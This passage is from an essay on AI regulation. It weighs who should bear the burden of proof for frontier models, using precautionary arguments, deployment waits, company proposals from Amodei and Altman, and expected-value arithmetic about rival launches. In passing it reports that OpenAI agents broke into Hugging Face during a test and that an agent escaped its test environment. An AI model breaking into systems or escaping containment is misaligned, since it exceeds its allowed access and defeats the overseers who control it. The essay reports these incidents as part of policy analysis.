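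The American legal scholar John McGinnis made an earlier case against restrictions in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He thought people exaggerated the danger of malevolent machines, and that if some countries gave up AI, they would leave it to more dangerous countries. He wanted governments to support research on safe AI rather than restrict AI.

Slow adoption gives little protection against a harm that can occur with only one user, or none. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the pace of AI adoption in hospitals or banks made no difference. Outside defenses can also fail if attackers get a new ability before defenders are ready for it.

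A more general reply is that the two sides don't need equally strong evidence. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticizes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering." He thinks a critic has to be extremely sure that such a warning is wrong before setting it aside. He suggests 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI.

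Price compares the situation with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers first recommended a delay, then gave in when NASA objected. NASA would normally have expected the company to show that the rocket was ready, but one of those managers, Robert Lund, later testified that they had ended up trying, without success, to prove it would fail.

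Price's principle concerns when to take a risk seriously, which requires a much lower probability of harm than forbidding something does. Suppose again that a model's benefit is 1 and the possible harm is 1,000, so the decision threshold is 0.1 percent. If the chance of harm is 0.05 percent, the regulator should permit the model, and launching it has an expected value of 0.5. But a study certain to reveal any danger would raise the expected value to almost 1, so the study would be worth almost half of the model's benefit. Even if the chance of harm were one in a million, the study would be worth a thousandth of the benefit, or $20 million for a model worth $20 billion. A harm can therefore be unlikely enough to permit the model and still be worth investigating.

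Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life legally oblige governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. Like the Rio version of the principle, this argument is a reply to the claim that regulators must wait for scientific proof, but it doesn't settle whether a government should ask for safety reports or forbid a release. It also relies on general agreement that the risk is above zero, and almost everything carries some risk.

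### Is it better to wait for evidence?

In a 2025 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and a large group of co-authors called for AI policy based on evidence. They wanted governments not to wait for evidence but to adopt policies that would produce it, such as encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. This approach is appealing because optimists and pessimists can support the same measures, since each group expects the evidence to prove it right.

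Stephen Casper and two co-authors warned the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that high standards of evidence favor inaction. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research on whether smoking caused cancer, and governments delayed. AI companies also heavily influence the research on their own models, so a lack of evidence can be misleading. Suppose independent researchers with full access would find evidence of a real danger 80 percent of the time, but researchers whose access depends on the company would find it only 20 percent of the time. If they find nothing, a 10 percent chance of danger falls to about 2 percent in the first case but only to about 8 percent in the second.

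Casper and his co-authors also want laws that produce evidence, so the two groups disagree less than the titles suggest. They mainly warn about what happens before that evidence arrives. A government that promises to follow the evidence still has to decide whether companies can release models while the evidence is inconclusive. If it doesn't decide, companies keep releasing them, and people who are worried about AI have the burden of persuasion even though nobody has argued that they should.

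### Should the burden grow with capability?

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction until it has made that help very hard to get. People who disagree about whether such models are coming soon can still agree on the promise. Those who think the models are decades away expect it to restrict the company very little, and those who expect them next year get protection in time.

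OpenAI acted on a commitment of this kind in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI started strengthening its security and monitoring without waiting for certainty, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

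Developers could also release models in stages, starting inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a fixed period after that, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 days later, the developer could use that version only for safety tests. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a particular version sooner.

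With a fixed wait, nobody has to judge a complicated safety argument. An auditor can easily check whether 10 days have passed. But a developer could spend those days on poor tests, so the wait alone is not evidence of safety. It works best when the developer must also report what the tests found.

An "FDA for AI" would give an agency the power to refuse deployment. Some supporters would rather copy aviation regulators, because critics often accuse the FDA of keeping good drugs from patients but hardly anyone thinks planes are too safe. This difference in criticism may come more from the products than from the agencies, since too much caution about planes mostly costs money, while patients can die waiting for a drug. AI may be more like drugs in this respect if it speeds up medical research as much as its developers expect.

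Amodei also chose aviation as his model in June. He wrote that a government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety." This resembles the rule for a new airliner, which can't carry passengers until its manufacturer has shown that the design meets official standards. But his list of specific measures would let the government block a model if it is "determined" to present unacceptable risks. Under that wording, a model with inconclusive test results would go on sale, although the first wording would keep it off the market.

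The company proposals of November 2026 leave a similar gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both public releases and internal uses that present "an unacceptable risk to the public." It would have to follow a well-defined process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But Amodei doesn't settle whether a release or use may go ahead if the government can't tell whether its risk is acceptable.

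The same day, Altman and Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, says developers would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each threshold. This puts the burden of persuasion on developers, who must stop unless they meet it.

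However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because Altman and Brockman suggest a threshold based on whether people can still monitor what models do, which could be quite strict. But without a judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had met its burden. Combining OpenAI's burden of persuasion with the government power that Amodei wants would be much stronger than either proposal alone.

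In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had made a related complaint about an essay Amodei published in September, which compared independent evaluators to bank examiners. Karpf replied that bank examiners matter only because the government can punish banks severely. He doesn't think the industry can restrain itself, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. By November, Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

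Amodei wants new models to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they can help to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
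|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. These figures are medians from a highly uncertain model. They suggest that delaying the use of each new model in research matters more than starting one training run late. But even two months is not long to work out how to show that a far more capable model is safe.

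### What if a rival launches instead?

So far, the comparison has been between a developer launching a model and nobody launching one. Developers often argue that if they held back, someone less careful would launch one instead. According to Lawfare, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier.

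Suppose a model's benefit is 1, the possible harm is 1,000 and the risk of that harm is 0.2 percent. Launching it has an expected value of 1 − 2, or −1, so a regulator should refuse permission if no other model would be launched instead. But suppose refusal might lead a rival to launch a model with the same benefit and a 0.5 percent risk. The rival's launch would have an expected value of 1 − 5, or −4. If the rival is 50 percent likely to go ahead, refusal has an expected value of −2, so permitting the first model is better. If the rival is only 10 percent likely to go ahead, refusal has an expected value of −0.4, so refusing is better.

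Write p for the first developer's risk, r for the rival's risk and q for the chance that refusal leads the rival to launch. With B for the benefit and H for the harm, refusing is better if

q × (r × H − B) < p × H − B

The more dangerous the rival is, the smaller q has to be:

| Rival's risk | Value of the rival's launch | Refusing is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −2 | 50% |
| 0.5% | −4 | 25% |
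| 1% | −9 | 11% |
| 2% | −19 | 5% |

If the rival is just as safe as the first developer, permitting the launch is never better. The argument therefore depends on the rival being more dangerous, not just close behind.

The better choice also depends on whether permission would stop the rival. Suppose the rival is 50 percent likely to launch if the regulator refuses the first model and 30 percent likely if the regulator permits it. Permission is then worth −1 for the first model and −1.2 for the rival's, or −2.2 in total if the benefits and harms can be added together. Refusal is worth −2, so it is now slightly better. Launching the first model might even lead the rival to launch sooner.

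Two developers can use the argument against each other. If each thinks its own risk is 0.2 percent and the other's is 0.5 percent, each may launch to keep the other from doing so. By either company's estimates, both launching would be worth −5, while neither launching would be worth zero. This is a strong reason for rules that apply to everyone. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

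A national law can't bind companies in other countries, but governments can make a foreign rival less likely to launch. In the example, export controls that cut the rival's chance of launching from 50 to 20 percent would make refusal worth −0.8, which is better than permitting the launch. Amodei wants both stricter rules at home and measures aimed at foreign rivals, namely tighter controls on selling chips to China and better protection against theft.

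He still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company therefore continues by default, and people who think AI can't be built safely have to persuade it otherwise.

Lifland starts from the opposite default, that nobody should build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. He expects this to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Both men worry about China,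 but they disagree about how much safety research can be done in a few extra months.

A regulator should be cautious about the argument from rivals, because almost any developer can make it. In the example, the answer can depend on whether the rival's risk is 0.2 or 0.5 percent, while the skeptical and concerned groups of forecasters differed more than a hundredfold about the risk from AI as a whole. A developer also has an obvious reason to call its competitors reckless. The regulator could sensibly place the burden of persuasion on whoever relies on the argument, and get evidence about foreign rivals from intelligence agencies, which don't profit from the launch. Even if the developer succeeds, it has shown only that refusal would be worse, not that its model is safe.

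### Which disagreements are about priors?

Three people might support launching the same model for different reasons. An engineer thinks its risk is 0.05 percent, so the launch is worth 0.5. An economist accepts the 0.2 percent estimate but thinks the harm would be 400 times the benefit instead of 1,000, perhaps because she gives less weight to future generations, so she values the launch at 0.2. A diplomat accepts both original figures but thinks a more dangerous rival is 50 percent likely to launch if this model is held back.

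Bad test results might change the engineer's mind. They would also matter to the economist if they were bad enough, but a philosophical argument about future generations could persuade her without any new tests. The diplomat might change sides because of a treaty, even if nobody's opinion of the model changed. If all three say only that the burden of proof is on the model's critics, nobody can tell what would change each person's mind.

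The main disputes about frontier AI can be divided in the same way:

| Dispute | Mainly about | What might change people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI more like earlier inventions or something new? | Priors | What models can do, and how quickly they cause harm |
| How long will it take to learn to build superintelligence safely? | Priors | Progress or failure in safety research |
| May a government restrict people because of a risk that reasonable people dispute? | Values | Arguments about liberty and who may decide |
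| How bad would extinction be compared with losing AI's benefits? | Values | Arguments about future generations and consent |
| Would holding back one developer help? | Rivals | Evidence about competitors, or an agreement they would keep |

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions partly because of a prior expectation that AI will spread slowly, and partly because of their view about what governments should be allowed to do to people. Faster adoption might weaken the first reason without affecting the second.

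Westover and people who want developers to show first that their systems are safe may share a prior, care equally about future generations and have the same opinion of China, yet disagree about whether reviewers would recognize a bad safety argument. Mowshowitz has a similar doubt about Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that careful work reduces the risk from today's systems, but doesn't think the industry's best practices are nearly good enough for superintelligence.

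A regulator could test the reviewers, at least, by giving them safety cases with deliberate mistakes and counting how many they catch.
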